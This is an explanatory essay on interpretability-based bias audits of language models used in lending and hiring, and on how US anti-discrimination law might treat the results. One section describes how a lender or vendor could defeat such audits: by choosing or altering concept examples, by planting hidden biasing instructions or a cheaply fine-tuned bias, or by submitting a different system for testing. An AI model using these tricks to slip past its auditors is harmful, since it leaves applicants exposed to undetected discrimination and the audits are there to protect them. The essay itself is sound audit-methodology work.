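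The average difference in the model's activity between the two sets of names grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a signal about race and then suppressing it. The lengths alone are weak evidence for that, because the scale of all the activity can change from layer to layer. Relative to the model's overall activity, the difference was about the same size at layer 46 as at layer 24, roughly 1%.

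The steering that reversed almost all the sampled approvals worked best in layers 18 to 24. Pushing applications with Black-associated names towards the white pattern had much less effect, and no push in either direction turned many denials into approvals. This is some evidence against the explanation that any strong push makes the model deny loans, since pushes in the opposite direction should then have had the same effect.

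As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann built new vectors from pairs of names within one racial group. These were far less effective, which suggests that the original vector captures more than the difference between any two names. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same factor of forty produced a smaller push. Some of the contrast could therefore come from length rather than race. A cleaner placebo would have the same length as the original.

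The pattern varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two sets of names equally in its decisions, but steering mainly flipped its decisions on applications with Black-associated names, and in later layers. An auditor who takes steering results as evidence of bias would have to conclude that Gemma-3 is biased against Black applicants and Qwen2.5 against white ones, although neither model's decisions favour either group. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted letters dropped below one half, so the model would mostly have written something else. Forcing a choice between the two letters produces a "decision" even then, so auditors should report the combined probability alongside the flips.

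Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. None of the features that differed most between the two sets of names was obviously related to race. The model may spread information about race over many features, or the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features may have been too few to isolate it. Their evidence about race therefore rests on the average difference between the two sets of names and the effect of multiplying that difference.

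### How big a push is realistic

A forty-fold push is far larger than any change an applicant would cause. Replacing a white-associated name with a Black-associated one moves the model's activity by about 1% of its size on average, so a forty-fold push moves it by about 40%. If the push is at right angles to the activity, it turns the activity by about 22 degrees. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a rough idea of the normal range by comparing its interventions on a Gemma 3 model with the variation among 3,000 ordinary runs. About 95% of pairs of ordinary runs were within 4.4 degrees of each other, and the interventions stayed within about eight degrees. The normal range will differ by task and layer, but a turn of 22 degrees is probably well outside it.

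The smallest push that Tripathy and Buckmann tried was five units, so their steering results don't include a push of realistic size. Estimating the effect of one unit requires an assumption about how the effect changes with the size of the push. If the relationship is linear and forty units flip every approval, one unit would flip 2.5% of approvals, lowering the approval rate by about 0.7 percentage points, from 27.3% to 26.6%. If approvals change only after the push passes some threshold above one unit, one unit would have no effect.

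The name swap doesn't quite settle which is right. The observed gap was 0.13 points, with 22 disagreements in 1,500 pairs, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.75 points against them. A gap of 0.7 points, which would mean 700 lost loans among 100,000 Black applicants, is just inside that range. An experiment with 6,000 pairs would roughly halve the margin of error and could probably distinguish the two possibilities. That result would be much more useful to a court than another experiment at forty units.

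A low multiplier can still produce a large intervention if the vector is long. Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference vector from layer 46, inserted it at layer 24, and found that a multiplier of ten was enough to flip every approval. They conclude that the late-layer difference carries information relevant to the decision, which seems right. But the difference vector is far longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, so multiplying it by ten could produce a larger intervention than multiplying layer 24's own vector by forty.

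In the trial and credit experiments, the steering range may be too wide even for the texts used to set it. One unit of λ there corresponds to one point on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the model links a text with one group rather than the other. If the dialect texts mostly scored between −0.2 and 0.3, for example, most of their scores would span half a point, compared with two points for the steering range.

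Keeping the push small lowers the risk of activating one of the dormant pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about, but doesn't remove it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this risk is hard to rule out because nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

### Trying to close a real gap

When a model's outputs differ by race, an auditor can remove the internal difference and check whether the gap shrinks. This comes much closer to showing whether the model's actual decisions relied on race than steering its representation of an approved applicant until the decision flips.

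The strongest example comes from Karvonen and Marks, who tested hiring models on real résumés with different names. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, four open-weight models had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. When the prompt also described the company, its location and its culture, larger gaps appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and scenarios, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

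Moving the race and gender directions to their midpoints cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under one point. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions in a separate set of invented scenarios, so they had not fitted them to the gaps they were trying to close. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college alumni network, such as Morehouse's or Emory's. Where there had been no bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. The models' decisions most likely depended on these directions, since a general effect on leniency could hardly explain all of these results.

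The evidence from lending is weaker than it first appears. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) simulated 197 mortgage applicants, with incomes, debts and credit scores patterned on real 2019 applications. They asked five open-weight models what interest rate to offer, changing only the stated race. On average, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more. Cook and Kazinnik compare this with an earlier estimate of 6.5 basis points for actual lending, after controlling for similar variables.

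They then added a race vector to the models' activity. The average gap fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 14 to 3.9 for Mistral, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 for the smaller Llama. Across all their experiments, the average reduction was about a third. No setting eliminated the differences. In one test, the average gap shrank while the number of applicants with unequal offers rose from 58 to 72.

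These reductions are weak evidence about whether the models were relying on race in the way the vector represents it. Cook and Kazinnik steered only one of the two groups at a time, and picked the group and the strength that brought the offers closest together. A vector that raised every applicant's interest rate would still narrow the gap if it were applied only to white applicants. The search also included a strength of zero, so it could never widen the gap it measured. To show that the vector matters, an auditor would want to tune a random direction in the same way and see how much of the gap it closes. A lender also could not easily use the method, since it would have to know each applicant's race to decide whom to steer.

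Removal can also fail when race certainly matters. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder on two Gemma-2 models reading hospital notes. They found a latent that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a latent for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The strength used here also calls for some caution, because Ahsan and Wallace chose it on separate notes with a score that rewarded a high rate of "yes" answers as well as fluent text.

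Deleting the latent had a large effect in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Deletion lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it only to 64%. Deletion had little effect in more realistic tasks, where Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to assess a diagnosis or decide on pain relief in cases that were identical except for the stated race. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" differed by race in all five tests. Deleting seven to nine race-related latents left the gap unchanged in three tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Deleting latents in five layers at once was no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests.

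In Case C, removing the race direction also leaves a gap unchanged. Poverty and house prices can't explain the gap in the clinical tests, because only race changed. The models were relying on race, and removing the direction failed to reveal it. The lender in Case C therefore can't treat an unchanged gap as proof that its model doesn't rely on race.

In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan describes the autoencoder as lighting up when race is informing a model's output. The paper supports a narrower claim, that an active race latent is evidence that the model represents race at that point. On the realistic clinical tasks, these latents had very little influence on the answers.

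### Two readings of Case B

On one reading, the steering result in Case B shows a latent risk, and an auditor should report it. Equal outputs in one test don't guarantee equal outputs elsewhere. The hiring models looked fair until the prompt described an employer, and the credit model looked nearly fair until the applications included strongly gendered names. Tripathy and Buckmann found that changes to the instructions or to a small part of the model could bring out a racial gap in approvals. A lender that rewrites its prompt or updates its model might turn Case B into Case A without noticing.

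There is also evidence that internal differences can arise without steering. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an expertise direction from sentences such as claims to have studied a topic for years. They then gave three open-weight models 111 résumés for a computing job under names associated with different races and sexes. The names changed where candidates fell along directions that could influence hiring, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Steering along the expertise direction did change hiring. In the smallest model, positive steering raised the rate from 50% to 75%, and negative steering lowered it to 25%.

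Fuentes and Mueller conclude that output tests underestimate bias, but their numbers are also consistent with an effect too small to matter. Suppose a name shifts the internal score 2% as much as steering does. Where steering changes the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, the name would then change it by half a point, or about half a candidate in 111. In one of the three models, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones, even though steering towards expertise slightly raised the hiring rate. A direction that can change a decision under steering may therefore affect ordinary decisions quite differently.

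On the other reading, Case B contains no unequal treatment. A model that understands English will represent the fact that some names are more common among Black Americans, just as a human loan officer will usually know an applicant's race, but either can have this information without using it to make decisions. If the officer approves the same people whatever their race, it would be odd to accuse them of discrimination because enough pressure could have made them discriminate. The conflicting directions in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 strengthen this reading, since it is hard to see what real treatment of applicants they could correspond to.

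The second reading fits the evidence better for decisions the lender has already made. A test on realistic applications is direct evidence of how the model treats applicants, while an extreme push is at best a reason to run more such tests. The latent-risk reading is more persuasive when the lender is deciding whether to deploy a model or how closely to monitor it, because the lender can't test every future prompt and applicant in advance.

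Testing with pushes no larger than the spread of the lender's actual letters could narrow the disagreement a good deal. That spread may be wider than the average difference between names suggests, because a letter that mentions a neighbourhood, a school and a church might lie several units from one that mentions none.

Within that range, the auditor should record changes in the approval score as well as in decisions, because a small shift would affect only borderline applicants, and a sample of 32 approvals may contain none. Moving every letter to the midpoint between the groups would then test whether anyone's actual decision depends on the direction. Equal approval rates could hide offsetting effects, with race helping some Black applicants and hurting others. Counting the individual decisions that change would reveal this, provided the auditor compares the count with the number changed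 by a random edit of the same size.

Name swaps need the same kind of baseline. In the mortgage experiment, changing the name changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs. If swapping one white-associated name for another also changes about 22 decisions, those differences are probably noise from changing names. If it changes only two or three, the model may be responding to race in individual cases even though the average gap is close to zero.

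## Whether the measured direction stands for race or sex

An auditor who reports a model's sensitivity to race has measured its sensitivity to a vector and labelled that vector "race". The label may be wrong because the vector represents something else, such as dialect or poverty, which is a problem of validity. The vector or the score may also change when the auditor repeats the procedure, which is a problem of reliability. A larger sample often improves reliability but not validity, because more examples of the wrong concept only make the measurement of that concept more precise.

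### Concepts that share a direction

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for the poverty of an applicant's neighbourhood and one for the applicant's race. The auditor's Black-associated texts average 1.5 units higher than the white-associated ones on poverty and 1 unit higher on race, so the difference between the averages is the vector (1.5, 1). If the model takes 0.4 off the approval score for each unit of poverty and does not use the race number, one step along this vector lowers the score by 0.6. The auditor would report a sizeable sensitivity to race, although the whole drop comes from the poverty number.

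Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this error on purpose in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so they knew which concepts each class depended on. When colour and shape were unrelated in the pictures, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In another version, every red shape was a triangle, and red got a high score too. But that model recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions. Race is similarly correlated with neighbourhood, wealth and schooling.

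The race vector in the trial experiments raises a similar problem. Cyberey and colleagues built it from tweets in African American Language with human translations into mainstream English, and from a set of machine-translated instructions. The two texts in each pair have roughly the same content, so differences in topic should mostly cancel out. But the vector may still reflect differences in formality, or in the class or region a reader would infer from the dialect.

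A Black applicant might write to a mortgage lender in mainstream English, as most probably do. If the vector represents only dialect, her letter lies at the "white" end. Steering along the vector would then estimate what would have happened had she written differently. Removing the vector would affect her letter as it would a white applicant's, even if the model had marked her down for her church or neighbourhood. A white applicant's informal letter might lie nearer the "Black" end than hers. The test could therefore miss discrimination against her and report racial bias where the model had penalised him for his style.

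There are reasons to think this vector captures more than dialect. Cyberey and colleagues weighted each text by how strongly the model itself linked it with one race. They also compared the vector with the one they built from identity texts. In the three models where both vectors came from the same layer, their cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.84. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and it would be close to 0 for two random vectors with thousands of dimensions. Still, a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a good deal of each vector is specific to its texts. Part of what they share might be a stereotype of how Black people write.

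The gender vector has a similar weakness, because it comes from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes and traits. If those sentences describe women as more cautious, steering towards "female" may also make an applicant seem more cautious, which a lender could lawfully prefer. The check against birth records is good evidence that the vector tracks gender, but it doesn't rule out that the vector also tracks other traits.

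An auditor could avoid outside texts by using the lender's own records of applicants' race and taking the difference between the model's average activity on Black and white applicants' letters. But that vector includes every average difference between the groups, including house prices and job histories. Moving all letters to the midpoint along it gives both groups the same average activity, and so the same average score from any later calculation that is linear in that activity. The approval gap would tend to shrink whatever had caused it, in Case C as well as in Case A, so this vector is too broad to identify discrimination. A dialect vector may be too narrow to detect it. Pairs of applications that differ only in a name are a better source than either, although names can also signal class.

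A direction's large effect on decisions does not show that it stands for race or sex. In the earlier example, the applicant's gradient was (0.5, −1.0), and a step along (0.6, 0.8) changed the score by −0.5. A step along (−1, 0) also changes it by −0.5, although the two vectors are 127 degrees apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the later layers ignore some directions, then to a linear approximation infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the output as any given steering vector.

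Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They extracted vectors for traits such as politeness in two different ways and found only small differences between the outputs, even though one pair of vectors had a cosine of −0.54. Since those two vectors point in largely opposite directions, the outputs may have been similar because neither vector had much effect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) shows a further problem with extraction, which is that when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector.

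### What a model stores and what it uses

The amnesic probing experiments showed that a classifier can read a property that the model doesn't need. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same thing, and also the reverse, in image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but those parts no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, those parts did influence the answer, but the probe could barely read the count from them.

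Cyberey and colleagues choose the layer partly by how well a straight boundary separates the two groups of texts. An auditor who does the same could choose a layer where race is easy to read but has no further effect on the output, and wrongly report that the model ignores race.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and tested which of them affected the model's behaviour. The features that best matched the probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones that affected its behaviour. An expert therefore can't identify the cause of a decision from the geometry of a race probe and has to intervene on the model.

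Removing a direction is such an intervention, but it may be incomplete. Nicolson (2024) notes in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* that using concept vectors assumes a concept is linear and either present or absent. Race has more than two categories, and a Black–white direction may carry little information about how a model treats Asian applicants. Even with two groups, deleting one direction can leave nonlinear traces of race. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes with extra layers that can detect such traces. After removing a direction, an auditor could train one of these probes to predict applicants' recorded race. If the probe succeeds, race is still available to the model, though the model may not be using it. Failure may mean that the information is gone or that the probe is too weak to find it.

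### Variation between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the vector varies when an auditor keeps the concept examples but draws new random examples for comparison. They prove that its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth. Their experiments with images, text and tables agree, including one that tested the concept "female" in a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

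By contrast, the variance of the standard TCAV share stopped falling, or barely fell, in most of their settings as they added examples. They attribute this largely to derivatives near zero that keep changing sign. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 loan applications have clearly positive derivatives, 300 have clearly negative ones, and 400 have derivatives almost exactly zero. If those 400 derivatives shift together, a tiny error in the vector makes them all positive in one run, for a share of 0.7, and all negative in the next, for a share of 0.3.

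To reduce the variation in scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.2 for one run and 0.04 for the average of 25 independent runs. For steering or removal, which use the vector itself, they recommend computing a single difference of averages from all the examples.

Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing the sample because each vector becomes noisier. If an applicant's true derivative is one standard error above zero when the auditor uses every example, a single vector gives the correct sign 84% of the time. Dividing the examples among 20 runs lowers that to 59% for each run, so the average is stable but much closer to 0.5. Their graded score uses one vector from the full sample and can match the average from several runs with no more variance. The graded score seems the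 better choice for an audit, since averaging over divided samples can make a real effect look negligible.

Neither remedy helps if the concept examples are poorly chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of examples for the same concept gave vectors with low cosine similarity.

### Layers, thresholds and multiple tests

Testing a different layer of a model can reverse the result. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' models, a cross had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could identify shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. Such conflicts were not the norm, but at least a quarter of the layers gave results with the opposite sign from the rest for 23% of the concept-class combinations in the shape models and 14% in a model trained on photographs.

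The threshold for a pass matters just as much. In Cyberey and colleagues' framework, a model passes if its average sensitivity does not exceed a threshold considered negligible. The four credit models had gender scores of 5.1, 3.7, 2.4 and 1.2 points per unit of λ, ignoring the sign. All four fail at a threshold of one point, two fail at three points, and none fails at six. With the other gender vector, the finance model's score drops from 3.7 to 2.2, so it passes at a threshold of three points.

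An auditor who tries many settings will also find some effects by chance. Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma-3 at 24 layers and seven strengths under four conditions, a total of 672 combinations. If steering had no effect, about 34 of these would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. Chance can't explain almost every approval flipping across several neighbouring layers, but it could easily explain a modest effect at one layer. Statistical corrections for multiple tests require stronger evidence from each test. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering at one strength had effects in both directions that looked significant individually, but after correction their p-values rose to 0.055, just above the cut-off.

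### When the lender runs the test

A lender that audits itself usually chooses the examples, the layer and the threshold, and it may repeat the test until it likes the result. It could also deliberately manipulate the test. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* showed that altering the example images can substantially change a concept's apparent importance without changing the model. Even random noise in the examples changed the scores. Other explanations have similar weaknesses. For instance, a Sobol' index for neighbourhood will fall if the lender draws its test applicants from only a few neighbourhoods.

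*GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from several layers into one, which made attacks on a single layer less effective. This would not stop a lender that controls the examples for every layer. The published attacks often try to make an irrelevant concept look important. A lender would instead want to hide a concept's importance, which is probably easier because a badly chosen direction is enough, and an outsider could hardly tell deliberate manipulation from poor work.

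A lender could also submit one system for testing and use another. Tripathy and Buckmann introduced a strong bias against Black-associated names by training fewer than 6,000 of Gemma-3's 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar of computing. They also searched for instructions that would have the same effect without mentioning race. When instructed to look for signs of "social credibility" in names and regional markers, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with white-associated names and 10% of those with Black-associated names. An outside auditor should therefore choose the examples, keep them from the lender until the test, and confirm that the parameters and instructions match those the lender uses.

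Keeping the concept examples secret also matters because vendors may train a model to pass the tests they expect. Cyberey and colleagues warn of this for output tests, but a vendor that knew the concept examples in advance could do the same with an internal test.

### Controls

The most basic control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used this to check vectors that switch a model between English and Chinese. The random vectors usually had much smaller effects, but they still shifted some larger models substantially towards English. The comparison needs many random vectors, because any single one may be unusually weak or strong. If the race vector were no different from a random one, it would have about a 1% chance of having a larger effect than all of 100 random vectors.

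Steering along the race direction might make the model more negative about everything, and a comparison with random vectors can't rule this out. For a similar reason, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested concept vectors on unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with "no", and found that they did not produce more "yes" answers. An auditor could steer along the race direction while asking whether Paris is in France. If the model starts answering "no", its loan denials under the same steering are very weak evidence of racial discrimination.

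Ahsan and Wallace asked their steered model to state the patient's race, and its answer changed from "not mentioned" to African American. This is good evidence that the feature represented race. But the feature also responded to cocaine use, so an auditor should ask the steered model about income, education and other correlates of race, and check that those answers stay the same.

Auditors face a harder decision when the race vector affects a concept relevant to the job, such as expertise, for which Fuentes and Mueller found a direction. If steering for race lowers a candidate's apparent expertise, the vector may be contaminated with real differences in qualifications, or the model may be underrating Black candidates, which is what the audit is meant to detect. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by building the vector from résumés that are identical except for the names, so that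 any difference in apparent expertise must come from the names.

| Control | Error it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many random vectors of equal length | Any strong push changes decisions | Whether the vector stands for race or a correlate |
| Placebo vectors from names within one racial group, scaled to equal length | Any change of name changes decisions | Class, if it differs between the groups' names |
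| Examples that cross race with dialect, such as Black writers using mainstream English | The vector follows dialect | Other correlates, which need their own crossed examples |
| A second, independent set of examples | The result depends on one collection | Stereotypes common to both collections |
| Unrelated questions and job-relevant concepts | The vector disturbs the model's other judgements | Whether a link between race and merit is the model's own bias |
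| A copy of the model with a known racial bias | The test is too weak to find bias | Whether it would find other forms of bias |
| Examples, layers and thresholds registered before testing | The auditor chose them to suit the result | Whether they were good choices |
| Removal and output tests on realistic applications | The model's real decisions don't depend on the vector | Effects that both tests miss |

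Agreement with removal and output tests is probably the most valuable of these for a claim about real applicants, but it can't replace the crossed examples. Steering, removal and an ordinary comparison of approval rates could all agree in the arithmetic example with poverty and race, even though the model doesn't use race.

### What could have gone wrong in Case C

Several of these failures could leave the approval gap in Case C unchanged after removal, even in a model that does rely on race:

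- The auditor built the direction from dialect, and nearly all the letters are in mainstream English.
- The examples were too few, too noisy or badly matched. When Nicolson and colleagues contrasted medical features of skin lesions with random images, the classifiers behind the vectors were right only 50–65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- The auditor removed race at a layer where the model had already finished using it, or from which later layers could reconstruct it.
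- The model stores race in several directions or in a nonlinear form.
- The lender chose or altered the examples so that the test would find nothing.

Other failures do not explain why removing the direction left the gap unchanged. Testing many layers produces false alarms, but it would not have this effect. The TCAV share is unstable, but removal doesn't use that score. Removing a vector that mixed race with poverty would probably have changed some decisions, because the model would also have lost information about poverty.

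The auditor could check whether the test was too weak by training a copy of the lender's model to penalise the racial cues in the letters, then repeating the removal at the same layer with the same examples. If the added gap remains, the original result gives the lender almost no support. If the gap disappears, a weak direction is a less likely explanation for the original result, though the original model might still use race in a form that the altered copy doesn't. The auditor could then change the church or school in each letter without changing the applicant's finances or the property. If approvals fall when the cues suggest a Black applicant, the removal test missed a problem with the lender's model.

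## Disparate treatment in United States law

Suppose the auditor in Case A has run all of these controls and shown that the model denied some loans because of what it inferred about the applicants' race. An American court would still have to decide whether to attribute that reason to the lender, because disparate treatment has to be intentional and nobody at the lender knew that the race direction existed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, argues that the opacity of many AI systems makes it impossible to detect whether they use protected characteristics. Internal tests have begun to make such detection possible, but they detect use by the model, and a disparate treatment claim is about the lender.

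Many people's reasons can influence a model. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists the people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who select that data and test the system, and the users who apply it. In Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law*, law professor Julian Nyarko points out that a disparity can come from one or more of several stages, which makes it hard to ask "Who intended what?"

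Removal shows what the model does now but not how it came to do it, so it doesn't answer Nyarko's question. An auditor could learn a little more by repeating the test on the model as the lender bought it. If decisions depend on race only after the lender's own training, the auditor can narrow the search to the lender's staff and data. Even then, the staff may have trained the model on old loan decisions without thinking about race.

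### Adverse action, cause and intent

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbids employers to reject, fire or otherwise discriminate against anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing people for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The Court also explained that a claimant must prove that the employer treated them worse than others in a similar position (an "adverse action"), that the protected attribute was a but-for cause of that treatment, and that the difference in treatment was intentional.

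The adverse action can be small. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant claimed that her department had transferred her because she was a woman. The Supreme Court required her to show only "some harm", a standard that a loan denial easily meets.

Under *Bostock*, a court looking for a but-for cause should "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. An event can have several such causes. For example, if one driver ran a red light, the other failed to signal, and the crash would not have happened without both mistakes, each mistake is a but-for cause. So the lender in Case A can't avoid liability by pointing to an applicant's debts if it would have approved a white applicant with the same debts.

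Title VII covers only employment. Loan applicants can sue under section 1981, an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Spital's *It Could Have Been Worse* lists banking among the areas section 1981 covers. The leading case on causation is *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). A Black-owned television company claimed that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race, and a lower court let the case go ahead on the theory that race might have played "some role". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard and held that the television company had to show that race was a but-for cause, which means comparing what happened with "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white".

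Since 1991, employees have had an easier option under Title VII. They can win by showing that a protected attribute was a motivating factor in an employer's decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision does not have to pay damages or reinstate the employee, but a court can still declare that it broke the law and order it to stop.

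The difference affects what an auditor should record. Suppose an employer's model accepts everyone who scores at least 50, and its race direction takes ten points off the scores of two Black candidates, lowering Adams from 55 to 45 and Brown from 40 to 30. Race is a but-for cause of Adams's rejection but not of Brown's, because 40 would not have been enough. If Brown could prove intent, she might still win a court order against the employer under Title VII. If she were instead a loan applicant suing under section 1981, she would probably lose. An auditor who records only the decisions that change would miss the effect of race on Brown's score.

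Brown might also argue that section 1981 protects the process of getting a contract as well as the final contract, a question *Comcast* left open. Justice Ginsburg, who favoured the broader view, gave the example of a lender that requires one reference letter from white borrowers and five from Black borrowers. The burden of a ten-point penalty seems very similar to that of the four extra letters.

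Intent is harder to establish than causation. In one passage of *Bostock*, the Court equates the two, describing intentional reliance on an employee's sex and then restating it as a case where "changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice". This is usually harmless with a human manager, who has usually noticed when a decision depends on an applicant's sex. But in Case A, changing the race signal changes the decision even though nobody intended it to. A judge who stresses the restatement would probably find disparate treatment there, while one who stresses the word "intentional" would not.

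### A classification that nobody wrote

One way round the problem is to treat the model as the lender's express policy. An employer that openly sorts people by race or sex discriminates whether or not it means them harm. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension fund that made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men because women live longer on average. Everyone agreed that the generalisation was true, but the Court ruled for the women because Title VII protects individuals, and many of the women would die earlier than the average man.

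In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.*, Blackmun (1991) applied the same principle to a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, to protect any children they might have. He wrote for the Court that the lack of a "malevolent motive" did not make the policy neutral.

In Case A, the argument is that the lender adopted the model as its rule for deciding on loans, and that the rule treats people worse when their letters suggest they are Black. The lender's aim of predicting defaults would be no better an excuse than the pension fund's aim of covering its costs. It also wouldn't help the lender if the race direction made the predictions more accurate.

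A model can reasonably be called a policy. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that an algorithm is one centralised process that applies the same criteria to everyone, unlike the separate decisions of thousands of managers in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as a single practice. Their argument is about disparate impact, but it applies equally to disparate treatment.

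It is much less clear that the policy contains a racial classification. In both *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls*, the employer's policy expressly distinguished between men and women, and Blackmun's opinion in *Johnson Controls* made the result depend on "the explicit terms of the discrimination". A vector that an auditor estimated by averaging a model's activity is hardly an explicit term of the policy.

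Banks and colleagues think courts will probably not treat an AI system's functional recreation of race as a racial classification, because the Supreme Court defines that concept so formally. They point to *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which a prosecutor removed Latino jurors, saying he doubted they would accept the official translation of Spanish testimony. Four justices held that this reason was race-neutral even though it might exclude many Latinos. Justice O'Connor added that a reason can be closely correlated with race without being "based on race". Banks and colleagues also argue that when a model relies on stand-ins for race, no human decision-maker has considered race.

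*Hernandez* doesn't fit Case A perfectly. The prosecutor's stated reason was about language, which is correlated with ethnicity. If the auditor's controls have ruled out dialect, poverty and other correlates, the model may be best described as responding to race, in which case O'Connor's distinction favours the applicant. *Hernandez* was also a constitutional case about a public official, while the lenders are private companies subject to statutes. But the four justices emphasised the intended consequences of a classification, and in Case A nobody intended any. Banks and colleagues are probably right about how the current Supreme Court would rule, even if *Hernandez* doesn't settle the matter.

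Other scholars read the cases the opposite way. In *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, Eyer (2021) argues that *Manhart*, *Bostock* and *Comcast* all rest on the idea that a defendant breaks the law whenever the outcome would have been different but for someone's protected status. Eyer's theory covers discrimination law in general, not models specifically, but under it the 60 applicants in Case A would have a strong claim. The Stanford AI Lab's guide also holds that a model can commit disparate treatment without receiving the protected attribute, since it can predict the attribute from other information. In Europe, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes a comparable argument about direct discrimination.

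Eyer's reading faces a difficulty because the Supreme Court kept the requirement of intent in *Bostock*. The opinion does reject one excuse that the lender in Case A might offer, that the model never saw anyone's race. The Court imagined a job application with a box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law even if it carefully avoids learning which applicants are Black. But that employer chose the box and knew what it meant, while the lender in Case A did not know that its model contained anything similar.

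The argument also has to rest on how the model uses race, not just on whether it has a race direction. If having one were enough, the model in Case B would be unlawful too, as would almost any language model.

### What a model can reveal about a person's motive

An applicant might instead use the measurement as circumstantial evidence about a human being. Courts usually organise such evidence using the three steps from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973): initial case, stated reason and pretext. In a lending case, the applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group and qualified for the loan, and that the lender turned her down but went on approving people with similar qualifications. According to *Comcast*, this sequence is a tool for assessing indirect evidence.

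Access to the model makes it easier to compare applicants. The Stanford AI Lab's guide gives the example of a company that fires a Black employee accused of theft but only suspends white employees accused of the same thing. In most disputes, the two sides argue at length about whether the people were comparable. Kim and Eisler point out that anyone with access to an algorithm can re-run it with one fact altered, which is impossible with a manager's judgement. In Case A, the auditor can compare each applicant with herself, keeping her income, debts and house the same in both runs.

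Re-running the model with the race direction removed can also undermine a lender's stated reason for denying credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. If a lender tells an applicant that her debts are too high, but the model approves her with the same debts in the re-run, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

A wrong explanation isn't necessarily a pretext, though. A pretext hides the real reason, and many federal appeals courts ask whether the decision-maker honestly believed the reason given. The lender's staff in Case A believed the model was responding to debts. Their mistake about the software is weak evidence of their attitude to Black borrowers.

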